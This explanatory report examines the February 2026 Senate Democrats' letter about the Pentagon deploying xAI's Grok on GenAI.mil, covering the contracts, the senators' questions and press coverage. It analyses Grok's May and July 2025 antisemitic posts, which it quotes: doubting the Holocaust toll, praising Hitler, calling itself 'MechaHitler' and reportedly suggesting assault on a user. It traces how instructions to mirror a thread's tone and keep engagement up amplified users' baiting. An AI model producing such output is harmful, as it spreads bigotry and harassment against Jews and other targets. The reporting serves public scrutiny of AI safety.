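# The Senate Democrats' letter on the Pentagon's use of xAI's Grok

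## What are Grok and GenAI.mil, and how did the two come together?

On 9 February 2026 six Democratic senators, led by Jon Ossoff of Georgia, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about his plan to put Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the Defense Department's network. The letter, which Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published, drew attention because Grok had produced antisemitic posts in the summer of 2025 and, more recently, fake pornographic images of real people. Under the plan, all of the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff would be able to use Grok.

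### Grok and the companies behind it

Grok is the name of a family of AI models from xAI and of the products built on them. The models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text in response to requests, and Grok can also make images and video. xAI released the first version in November 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Most people who have encountered Grok know it as a bot on X, formerly Twitter. A user tags the bot's account in a post, and it replies in the same public thread, where strangers can read the answer, share it or try to provoke a worse one. Grok also has its own app and website for private chats.

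The Grok chatbot on X is easy to confuse with the model it runs on, but the difference matters for judging the senators' worries. A chatbot's behavior depends partly on the model's training and partly on what the company adds to it: a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), filters that block some requests or answers, and tools such as a search of recent posts. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model. When the public bot produces something vile, the cause may be the model itself, and any product built on that model could then have the same problem. But if the cause is the instructions or tools used on X, a version with different ones might never have it.

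Grok for Government is the version of Grok for US agencies. xAI (2025) announced it on 14 July 2025, originally as xAI For Government. It offered agencies Grok 4 and the search and tool-use features of xAI's commercial products. It also offered some customers custom models for national security work, installed by engineers with security clearances. A government buyer's version could therefore be close to the commercial product or quite different from it.

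Which of these the Pentagon got is hard to tell from outside. When the Department of War launched its version in August 2026, it listed three reasoning modes (Auto, Fast and Expert), customizable workspaces and reusable "playbooks" for storing an office's know-how. It gave no model number and did not describe the system prompt or the content filters. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department; an official change would take an act of Congress.)

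The companies behind Grok are all Musk's businesses. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and two years later combined it with X under one holding company, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described as "saddled with billions of dollars in debt". On 2 February 2026, a week before the senators wrote, Musk announced that SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, had bought xAI. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reported that the purchase included X and Grok. The senators asked about the sale too, because SpaceX was already a defense contractor.

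xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said the company would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). All three names refer to the same business, which the 2025 contract documents call xAI.

The Pentagon named Starshield AI as the supplier of Grok for Government in August 2026 but did not explain what it was. Starshield itself is well known as SpaceX's satellite business for governments. SpaceX's *Supporting National Security* describes three lines of work in that business: satellites with sensors, secure communications, and satellite bodies that carry a customer's own equipment. SpaceX told investors in its share prospectus that it saw Starshield as a way to grow in the government market, according to Washington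 Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

Press accounts of Starshield AI do not quite agree. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) tied it to Musk and treated it as the company that had signed the Pentagon's 2025 contract, although the Pentagon had named xAI at the time. Fortune (2026) reported a day later that SpaceXAI runs Grok and had received the contract. The most likely explanation is that SpaceX put its government brand on xAI's product after the merger. It is unclear whether Starshield AI is a separate company, a division or only a trade name.

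### GenAI.mil and the levels of secrecy

GenAI.mil is an internal Pentagon website where staff use commercial AI models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025, when Hegseth emailed the whole workforce to introduce what he called "a giant step toward mass AI adoption across the department" (Air Force Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). At first it offered only a special version of Google's Gemini, but officials said then that Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok would soon join it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Nine months later the Pentagon counted more than 1.7 million people who had signed on, though that figure doesn't measure how much they used the site.

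The sensitivity of information determines whether staff may type it into GenAI.mil. Public information, such as a published regulation, needs little protection. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), such as personnel records, is not secret, but the government must still protect it. A cloud service needs the right security authorization to handle CUI, and the Pentagon grades these authorizations by "Impact Level". GenAI.mil works at Impact Level 5 (IL5), which Vincent describes as the highest authorization for systems that hold non-public, sensitive but unclassified data.

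The Pentagon's examples of what Grok would do at this level are routine. An acquisition official might use it for market research before a purchase, or a logistician might use it to manage a supply chain. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of travel forms for ChatGPT, which joined the site the same day as Grok.

An IL5 authorization concerns the security of the place where data is stored, not whether a model's answers are accurate or free of bigotry. A chatbot could meet every IL5 requirement and still tell a user that the Holocaust did not happen. The authorization therefore helps a good deal in answering the senators' questions about data, but very little in answering those about content.

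Secret information belongs on classified networks, which are separate from the government's ordinary ones. IL5 approval does not cover classified networks. An intelligence analyst who wants an AI summary of secret reports may not paste them into GenAI.mil and has to use a model that runs on a classified network.

xAI drew the same line in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), its statement on the deal that brought Grok to the site. It described one product for everyday office work at IL5 and, as a second partnership, a family of models "to support classified operational workloads".

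A company can supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work without being on GenAI.mil, as Anthropic did. Claude never reached GenAI.mil because Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them. But Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the Pentagon was still moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's products in September 2026. News that the Pentagon "uses" a company's AI may refer to either GenAI.mil or classified work, which carry very different risks.

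### From the first contract to the December agreement

The Pentagon's dealings with xAI became public on 14 July 2025, when it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the department's AI programmes, awarded the contracts to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out tasks with many steps rather than only answering questions. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon did not specify the missions, though it had earlier named intelligence analysis and logistics among the areas where it wanted AI.

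Six days before the Pentagon announced the contract, the public Grok bot on X had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." A contract of this size presumably takes more than a week to prepare, so the Pentagon had probably chosen xAI before the posts appeared, but it still went ahead with the announcement.

xAI called the award a "$200M ceiling contract", meaning that the government can pay up to $200 million but may spend far less. News reports often shorten this to "a $200 million contract", which makes the award sound larger than it may have been. When they announced the award, the December agreement and the August 2026 launch, neither the Pentagon nor xAI said how much had been paid. More than a year after the award, Fortune still reported only the "up to" figure.

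Critics also asked how xAI had become one of the four. In a September 2025 letter to the Pentagon, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited press reports that xAI was a "late-in-the-game addition" made after Trump had returned to office. According to those reports, nobody had considered xAI for such contracts before March 2025, and it lacked the track record that usually precedes a defense award. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), from Warren's office, lists what she wanted to know from the Pentagon: the full scope of xAI's work, how its contract differed from the other three, and who would be accountable for any failure of Grok.

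This evidence is secondhand, from a senator relaying press reports. It raises the suspicion that Musk's influence helped xAI, because in the spring of 2025 he was working from inside the White House to cut federal spending, and his own company then appeared on a list from which it had been missing. But xAI was only two years old and had released Grok 3 only in February 2025, so officials may have had little reason to look at it sooner. By the time of the award, Musk and Trump had also fallen out in public that summer, and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, as Albon notes. If the reports are right, they establish that xAI was a late addition, but not why it was added.

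The next deal covered the whole federal government. On 25 September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced that any agency could have Grok for 18 months for a total of 42 cents, or 28 cents a year. In the announcement, xAI co-founder Ross Nordeen also promised a team of engineers to help (GSA, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reports that xAI's offer ends in March 2027 and that OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT.

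The 42-cent price is presumably meant to get civil servants used to Grok before the discount runs out. The deal also gave agencies a path to upgraded versions under FedRAMP, the government's common security programme for cloud services, but progress was slow. In April 2026 FedScoop reported that xAI was still seeking FedRAMP's High authorization, which covers the most sensitive unclassified work and requires meeting more than 400 security controls. The Department of Agriculture was its sponsor. Agencies could therefore buy Grok well before it was cleared for their more sensitive files.

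On 22 December 2025, about two weeks after GenAI.mil opened, the Pentagon announced the agreement that the senators would later object to. In *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, it said it would build xAI's systems, "based on the Grok family of models", into the site. It aimed for a first deployment in early 2026, at IL5, for all military and civilian personnel. Users would also receive "real‑time global insights" from X, which the Pentagon expected to give them "a decisive information advantage". The Pentagon's announcements described no such social media feed for any other model on the site, and this one connected the government product to the platform where the public bot had got into trouble. The Pentagon's launch announcement in August 2026 did not mention the X feed.

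The Pentagon gave no price for the December agreement and did not mention the July contract, so it is unclear whether the work counts toward the $200 million ceiling. It is also unclear whether Grok had its security approval by then. The Pentagon wrote of "newly IL5-certified capabilities", but on the same day xAI described what its product could do "when made generally available at IL5", which suggests this had not happened yet.

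Hegseth repeated the plan in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026. When the senators wrote to him in February, staff could not yet open Grok on GenAI.mil, and the target date was later moved from early 2026 to 31 August.

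## What did the senators write, and what did they ask?

The letter is less than two pages long and contains two paragraphs of complaint, four numbered questions and a short closing. The senators dated it 9 February 2026 and gave Hegseth three weeks, until 2 March, to reply. The Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) put it online on 10 February. Ossoff's five co-signers were Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, Adam Schiff of California, Richard Durbin of Illinois, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Raphael Warnock, who represents Georgia with Ossoff.

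Some of the six senators sit on committees that deal with defense. The Congressional Record's *Subcommittee Memberships of the Senate Committee on Appropriations for the 119th Congress* (2025) lists Durbin on the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's yearly spending bill and Ossoff as the senior Democrat on the one for military construction and veterans. The U.S. Senate's *Committee Assignments of the 119th Congress* and Congress.wiki's *Committee on Armed Services* list none of the six on Armed Services, the Senate's main committee for overseeing the military. Elizabeth Warren, who had pressed the Pentagon about xAI's contract five months earlier, is a member of that committee.

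Ossoff, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen had already signed a letter about Grok in July 2025. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, asked Musk how xAI tested new versions of Grok before releasing them. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, led that effort. Rosen said later that year that xAI had failed to answer any of the questions, according to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen. In February the senators asked the Pentagon, rather than xAI, a similar question about testing.

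No Republican signed this time. That may be because the target had changed from a chatbot to a decision by Trump's defense secretary, which is politically riskier for a Republican senator to criticize.

### What the senators alleged

The senators wrote that Grok had a "reported recent track record" of promoting Holocaust denial, spreading racist ideologies and generating deepfake pornography of children. They described its antisemitic posts in summer 2025 and its more recent fake pornographic images of real people, and said this output had triggered "various investigations of the platform". They did not name any investigator, and "the platform" could mean either Grok or X.

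All five of the letter's footnotes link to news stories. One story covers Hegseth's announcement that Grok was coming to the Pentagon, and another covers SpaceX's purchase of xAI. The other three, from the Guardian, NPR and the Washington Post, are the cited evidence on Grok's behavior. The senators cited no technical test and did not claim to have run one.

Press reports can be good evidence that a public chatbot produced a particular post, because reporters can see and save the post. They are much weaker evidence of how often the model produces such posts, or of whether a government version with different instructions and filters would produce them at all. The senators called the potential use of the model by a federal agency "troubling" and asked what the Pentagon had done about the risk, but they did not claim that a government version would produce such posts.

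One of the senators' few specific claims has the wrong date. They dated Grok's statement that it was "skeptical that six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust" to the summer of 2025. The July letter to Musk contains the same phrase but dates it to May, after an update to Grok on 14 May. Whoever drafted the February letter probably took the wording from the July letter and merged the May remark with the July posts praising Hitler.

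The slip doesn't make the charge false. If anything, it makes the senators' case look weaker than it is, because two outbreaks about two months apart look more like a pattern than one bad summer does. xAI had blamed the May remark on an "unauthorized modification" of Grok, so a second outbreak in July also raised the question of whether xAI's repairs had worked.

### The four questions

In January Hegseth promised that Grok would "go live later this month", according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, but it was still not live in February. The senators correctly described the launch as still to come, writing that Grok "will join" Google's model, and were asking about a plan that the Pentagon could still change.

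In their first question, the senators asked what guidance, processes and restrictions the department had placed on the use of AI, and whether it planned to revise them as more AI tools arrived. A full answer would have listed the policies in force, identified those that apply to chatbots, and named the office that approves new models. It would also have explained what staff may not enter into a model and which decisions they may not leave to it.

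Some of this was already public. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that Hegseth, in his memo launching GenAI.mil, had described the site as suitable for tasks such as writing documents and doing research. That description covers permitted uses, but the senators had also asked about restrictions.

The question about revising the guidance was harder to answer because Hegseth had announced changes in the speech that prompted the letter. He redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" governing the department. He also created a team that could waive requirements not set by statute. The senators didn't mention either change, but a full answer would have had to cover which of the older restrictions still applied and whether the team had waived any of them for Grok.

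The second question is the only one that follows directly from the allegations. The senators asked what steps the department would take to address the risk of Grok promoting antisemitic or racist conspiracy theories and sexual content. In a sub-question, they asked whether officials had reviewed the earlier incidents before Hegseth's announcement, and whether officials had made a "comprehensive review and comparison" of Grok and other generative AI platforms. If so, the senators wanted to know what the department had decided about preventing similar incidents.

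A useful reply would have first identified the version of Grok, its system prompt and filters, and whether image generation was switched on. It would then have given test results. The natural test is red teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The testers would give Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT the same provocative prompts and count how often each model produced something unacceptable. The Pentagon could then have said what failure rate it would tolerate, how staff should report a bad answer, and who could switch Grok off.

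The senators also asked how the department would ensure that such incidents "will not occur". No official could honestly promise that about any current chatbot, so measured rates of such incidents would have been more useful than an assurance.

The dates in the sub-question matter too. The Pentagon signed its December agreement with xAI more than five months after the posts praising Hitler, so it had ample time to review them first. But the news story that the senators cited about the images appeared on 6 January 2026, two weeks after the signing and only about a week before Hegseth spoke. A thorough review in that week seems unlikely, and the Pentagon could have admitted it hadn't done one then without much embarrassment if it had done one since.

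In his speech, Hegseth had said the department would judge models on whether they were factually accurate, relevant to the mission and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". A chatbot that denies the Holocaust clearly fails on accuracy. But a sexual image of a colleague contains no factual claim, and the standard does not mention harassment or bigotry, so the department would have had to cite some other rule against them to answer the senators fully.

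In their third question, the senators quoted Hegseth's promise to "make all appropriate data available across federated IT systems for AI exploitation". They asked how the department would protect servicemembers' privacy when it used Grok, and whether any guardrails for their data already existed.

The quotation matches the official transcript, and its context makes the concern understandable. Hegseth complained that too much military data was kept in separate databases that others could not use. He told each service to hand over a catalog of its data within 30 days, ordered officials to report within seven days any refusal to share data, and called "data hoarding" a national security risk. The written strategy that accompanied the speech extended the catalogs to "all classification levels" (Department of War, 2026).

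Hegseth did not say that Grok would receive any of this data. His order covered AI in general, and the senators linked it to his announcement about Grok earlier in the speech. That link is reasonable but unproven. A soldier's medical file can reach an AI model because someone pasted it into a chat, or because engineers connected the model to the database that holds it, which would expose far more people.

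Most importantly, a full answer would have stated plainly what Grok would be connected to. It would also have explained which data counts as "appropriate" and whether that includes personnel, medical and family records. Finally, it would have said how long the system keeps a record after someone enters it, whether xAI may train on it, and who checks for misuse.

The senators' fourth question was whether X "or any third party" would have access to the department's "prompts, outputs, logs, or corpus generated inputs used by Grok". Prompts are what users type, and outputs are what the model returns. Logs are records of that use and may show who asked what and when. "Corpus generated inputs" is not a standard term, but it probably means material from the Pentagon's own document collections that a system feeds to Grok along with a user's request.

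A full answer would have said, for each company and each of those four kinds of data, whether employees could see the data, for what purpose, and which contract term limited their access. A flat "no" would have left much of this unclear. For instance, a supplier's engineers sometimes need to look at logs to fix a fault, and a ban on training with the data wouldn't by itself stop them from reading it.

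The question's wording also left a gap. Because xAI was the Pentagon's direct supplier, the department could have argued that the company was not a "third party" and left it out of its answer.

In the sub-question, the senators asked how the department would deal with the possibility of SpaceX, as xAI's new owner, gaining access to the same data. They didn't spell out the danger, but it is presumably commercial. A contractor that could read officials' chats might learn what the Pentagon planned to buy, what it thought of a rival's bid, or how much it was willing to pay. A good answer would have described a barrier between xAI's staff and the SpaceX teams that compete for contracts, and identified who outside the company checks that it works.

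### What they left out

The six Democratic senators asked Hegseth for an explanation, but did not ask him to drop Grok or to delay it until he had replied. They closed by granting that AI "can facilitate innovation" if the government uses it in line with the national interest and "standards of decency".

The senators also did not raise weapons or targeting, even though Hegseth had said at SpaceX that the department would not employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He had also said that leading models would soon be on "every unclassified and classified network", but the senators wrote only of "the Pentagon network", as if there were only one. The Pentagon could therefore have answered for GenAI.mil alone and left out any use of Grok for classified work, where a mistake could kill people.

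The senators also did not mention Musk's personal control over Grok, although House Democrats had warned Hegseth about a product "subject to the whims of an unaccountable CEO", according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025).

The senators also asked only about Grok by name. On the date of their letter, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT was coming to the same site. The questions about rules, privacy and access to logs apply almost equally to ChatGPT and Gemini. Grok's record and its link to SpaceX were reasons to start with it, but Congress would have learned little from an answer limited to Grok about Gemini, which staff were already using.

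### How the letter reached the public

Only one of the four questions is about hateful or sexual output, although the public heard mostly about antisemitism. Two of the others are about data, and one is about general rules.

The emphasis on antisemitism began with the senators' own offices. The press release from Senator Jon Ossoff's office, *Sen. Ossoff, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense’s Use of AI* (2026), describes Grok later in its headline as "Software Known for Antisemitic Content". The release quotes both paragraphs of allegations and lists six earlier actions Ossoff took against antisemitism, but does not mention the data questions. The headline also refers to the department's "use" of Grok, which the department had not yet switched on, and to an "inquiry", which was the letter itself.

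Schiff, Van Hollen and Hickenlooper issued releases under nearly the same headline. Hickenlooper is the senior Democrat on the Senate's subcommittee for consumer protection, technology and data privacy. *Hickenlooper, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense’s Use of AI Software* (2026), from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, mentions that seat but not the two questions closest to the subcommittee's work. *Van Hollen Joins Ossoff, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense’s Use*, from the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, includes the whole letter under the announcement.

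Reporters mostly followed the press releases. Five minutes after Ossoff's office posted its statement, Bloomberg Government published *Grok Bot Usage By Defense Department Queried By Senate Democrats* (Clifford, 2026), a brief that described the senators' concern as "antisemitic and other dangerous content". *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism*, which Jewish Insider marked as an exclusive, did mention data privacy, at the end of one sentence.

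*Senate Democrats press Pentagon on reported plans to use Grok AI*, Wagenheim's article for the Jewish news agency JNS, leaves out both data questions. It also says that Grok "encouraged active engagement" with neo-Nazi accounts, a different and worse charge that is not in the letter. Ossoff's staff had written that Grok spread antisemitic posts through "its prompted engagement with neo-Nazi accounts", which seems to mean that it was replying to them.

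Jewish Insider and JNS write for readers with a particular interest in antisemitism, which helps explain their choice of angle. The angle also reflects the letter itself, because everything the senators alleged about Grok concerned the content it produced. They offered no evidence that xAI, X or SpaceX had ever mishandled government data, so the letter gave reporters two vivid scandals to cover but only questions about logs.

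## Why did Grok produce antisemitic posts in 2025?

Grok produced antisemitic posts in May and again in July 2025. xAI blamed changes to the bot's instructions both times, rather than the underlying model. For July, the evidence mostly supports xAI's account of what triggered the posts. It is much less clear that the model, which a government version of Grok might share, played no part.

### The Holocaust remark in May

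In mid-May 2025, Grok wrote on X that mainstream sources put the number of Jews murdered by Nazi Germany at around six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". It added that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes, though it called the scale of the killing undeniable. The doubt was baseless, because extensive historical evidence supports the figure. Czopek (2025) classed the remark as Holocaust denial in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a review of Grok's failures for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

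That week, Grok was already answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. On 15 May xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company blamed the Holocaust remark on the same change. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from modifying them without review.

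This explanation fits the South African replies much better than the Holocaust remark. An order to bring up one political topic explains why Grok did so in a thread about baseball, but not why it would doubt the Holocaust's death toll. Another instruction from about the same time may explain the remark better. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that an update some two months before July told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Grok's remark about figures "often cited by mainstream sources" closely resembles that instruction. The resemblance is only suggestive, but if the instruction did cause the remark, Grok was following xAI's own policy, and a rogue employee need not have been involved.

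### The posts of 8 July

In the weeks before the second episode, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. On 21 June he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. Czopek found plainly false claims among the replies, including one that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions of people. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

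Around that holiday weekend, xAI also changed Grok's published system prompt. (Czopek dates the change to the weekend itself, Quiroz-Gutierrez to Monday 7 July.) xAI added a line telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and another telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate.

The posts that made news came on Tuesday 8 July. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok attacked the supposed author for her Jewish-sounding surname. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok chose Hitler, and it later called itself "MechaHitler". Jewish Insider reported that it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and sexually assaulting him. According to the letter to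 Musk published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

xAI froze the bot's X account that evening. Users could still talk to Grok in private chats, according to the California television station KEYT, so the company evidently thought the trouble was confined to the public bot.

When users asked Grok why it was now writing antisemitic posts, it replied that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened its filters. Members of Congress later quoted this reply to Musk as a clue to the cause, but it is a weak clue because a chatbot usually can't inspect changes to its own software. Musk had announced the improvements on X four days earlier, and Grok may have put together a plausible answer from what people were saying there.

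### xAI's account of the fault

xAI apologized late on Friday 11 July and gave an unusually detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) sets out. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated an "upstream code path" for the X bot, apparently part of the software that prepares a request before the model answers it. The update switched a set of old instructions back on, and they changed how the bot interpreted users' posts.

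Engineers noticed the bad replies the next morning. To find the cause, they ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which removal made the problem disappear. They traced the behavior to three of the old instructions, which were to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct, to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the answer, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

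These instructions could go wrong together because the bot read the thread before it replied and picked up hateful language from hateful threads. Its reply then became part of the thread, and the next user could push the bot further. xAI said the instructions had reinforced whatever leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech, and had made the bot put engagement ahead of refusing.

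The update was live for 16 hours, until about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July. According to Czopek's timeline, Grok's account began to disown its earlier posts at roughly that time. xAI then deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

Musk had written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This is true of many of the posts, since users were plainly baiting the bot. But Engadget notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. If xAI's account is right, the bot was compliant because of instructions in xAI's own software.

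xAI gave its fullest defense in August, when Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, answered a letter that 20 House members had sent to Musk on 10 July. The Democrats Tom Suozzi and Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Don Bacon led the letter. In her reply, which Jewish Insider obtained, Lim called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said it was in the bot's "integration layer on X", the software that connects the model to the social network. She said xAI had not altered the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), its training data or its fine-tuning (extra training that shapes a model's behavior). She wrote that other services using the same model were unaffected.

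### Did the model play a part?

Lim said that the update had not changed the model. This does not rule out that the model was already unusually likely to praise Hitler when given the wrong instructions.

The House members had made this argument a month before she wrote. In their letter, printed in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Congressman Gottheimer, 2025), they pointed out that Grok readily produced Nazi ideology once certain filters were gone. They asked Musk why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights. They also asked whether xAI had trained Grok on material that promotes Nazism.

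They were right that instructions alone don't supply the content. None of the three lines that xAI blamed mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler, so Grok must have got its material from its training, the threads it was reading, or both. But almost any large model has learned from internet text that includes neo-Nazi memes, and can imitate them. Grok's ability to produce such text is therefore weak evidence that it was more inclined to do so than its rivals. A fair test would give several companies' models Grok's old instructions and the same hateful threads. xAI's published account covers only the instructions that caused the trouble in its own bot.

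Musk partly agreed with the House members. On 12 July he complained that it was hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to the AI news site Maginative. He hoped a later model would be better. His comments are consistent with Lim's statement that the update did not change the model, but they suggest that the model needed fixing too.

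According to Futurism, a person who had worked closely with Grok's models told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version on X seemed to lack some basic controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training. That would mean the raw model was not at fault, but it would contradict Lim, because controls added in later training are part of the finished model, not its connection to X. The anonymous source was apparently judging the July version from outside.

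The system prompt also makes it harder to see the posts as purely accidental. The old line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct closely resembles the one xAI had just publicly added. xAI removed the old wording but kept a milder form of the policy. After the repair, the published prompt still included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims when Grok had empirical evidence for them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

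xAI probably had some reason to think the milder form was safe. The public line required evidence, which the old one did not, and it did not mention copying a user's tone. The instruction to mirror the thread seems more likely to be the main cause, since it explains why Grok's language got so close to that of the people provoking it.

The Decoder reports that in tests by the New York Times, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, especially those on government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. So a few sentences of instructions can change many of Grok's answers, but what the model learned in training still limits their effect.

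The name "MechaHitler" also turned up in Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July to replace the Grok 3 model running on X. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI later admitted that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes returned the "MechaHitler" meme. The new model had treated news of Grok 3's scandal as information about itself. This was a silly mistake rather than a hateful one, and xAI changed the prompt to stop it. But the mistake came through a search tool rather than the old instructions, and xAI was offering Grok 4 to government agencies that same month.

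### What lawmakers asked about testing

The House members asked mostly about causes, including what xAI had changed before 4 July, why, and what in the training had led to the posts. They also asked what safeguards Grok had when it first became public. The letter of 21 July 2025, which 14 senators and two House members signed, covered testing in much more detail. Its leaders, Jacky Rosen and James Lankford, asked which safety tests xAI completed before releasing an update, and whether any measured the risk of Grok promoting antisemitism or violence against Jews. They also asked whether xAI had followed a different process before the updates of 14 May and 4 July, and whether it had seen warning signs and released the updates anyway.

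They also asked which checks xAI had introduced after its promise in May. This was the most awkward question for the company, because the July posts appeared less than eight weeks after that promise. The checks may have existed but not covered the cause of the posts. xAI had promised to review edits to the system prompt, but the July fault came from a code change that restored old instructions. A reviewer who looked only at new prompt text could have missed it.

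Lim told the House members that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update, but either nobody ran them on the 7 July change or they didn't include the sort of hostile thread that the bot encountered on X every day. She also wrote that xAI had since added tests before release, which suggests that the earlier ones were incomplete. Suozzi thanked the company for a thorough response, but Rosen said her group got no answers.

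At a Senate hearing later in 2025, Rosen asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to commit to keeping antisemitic AI out of federal agencies. According to Rosen's office, Kratsios promised only to carry out President Trump's order that the government buy "truth-seeking and accurate" models. He agreed that the posts she described obviously failed that standard, but did not accept that they had disqualified Grok.

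### How Grok compares with other chatbots

The best-known comparison comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism. Its first study of the subject, *Generating Hate* (2025), covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not Grok. It found the most bias in Meta's Llama.

The ADL added Grok in a much larger study that it published on 28 January 2026, 12 days before the senators wrote to Hegseth. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats that researchers held with six models between August and October 2025, on 37 topics in three areas: classic anti-Jewish tropes, hostility to Zionism, and extremism. They used survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and images, and both people and AI systems judged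 the answers.

Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, behind Claude (80), ChatGPT (57), DeepSeek (50), Gemini (49) and Llama (31), according to JNS's *'Early enough' to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*.

Grok's score of 21 reflects how well it recognized and rebutted hateful ideas, not how often it praised Hitler. A model could lose points on the ADL's test by summarizing a bigoted text without objecting to it. The researchers also imitated ordinary users rather than people trying to bypass the model's safeguards. The results therefore concern a more everyday failure than Grok's posts in July.

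There are other reasons to be cautious about the ADL's ranking. Its second area is politically contested because people disagree about when hostility to Zionism is antisemitic, and the overall score combines that area with Holocaust denial. Some of Grok's July posts targeted the ADL, though that alone would hardly explain a gap this large. Rankings can also change quickly as companies replace their models, and the ADL warned that its figures reflected one moment. The 2025 study found Claude particularly biased against Israel, but Claude ranked first by a wide margin in the later one.

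Even so, the study is the strongest public evidence against the idea that Grok's problem ended with the bug. The research began in August, after xAI had deleted the old instructions, so those three lines did not lower Grok's score. The cause may have been the model or other instructions in the public product, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

The six models on average did worst when the researchers asked them to summarize documents, which is the sort of task Pentagon staff would give a chatbot. Some supplied arguments for a hateful theory without indicating that it was harmful or false. Gemini and ChatGPT, the Pentagon's other choices for GenAI.mil, also did poorly overall, but they scored more than twice as high as Grok. The senators asked Hegseth whether officials had compared Grok with its rivals, but they did not cite this comparison, which was already public.

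A smaller ADL test in March 2026 provides less evidence about Grok in particular. Researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight prompts about Iran, Israel and the war then under way, and collected 800 answers in English and Persian. All four models rejected antisemitic ideas less reliably in Persian, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026). Grok stood out for citing X users, including a Star Trek fan account and one that appeared to impersonate Iran's supreme leader.

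### Would a Pentagon version share the problem?

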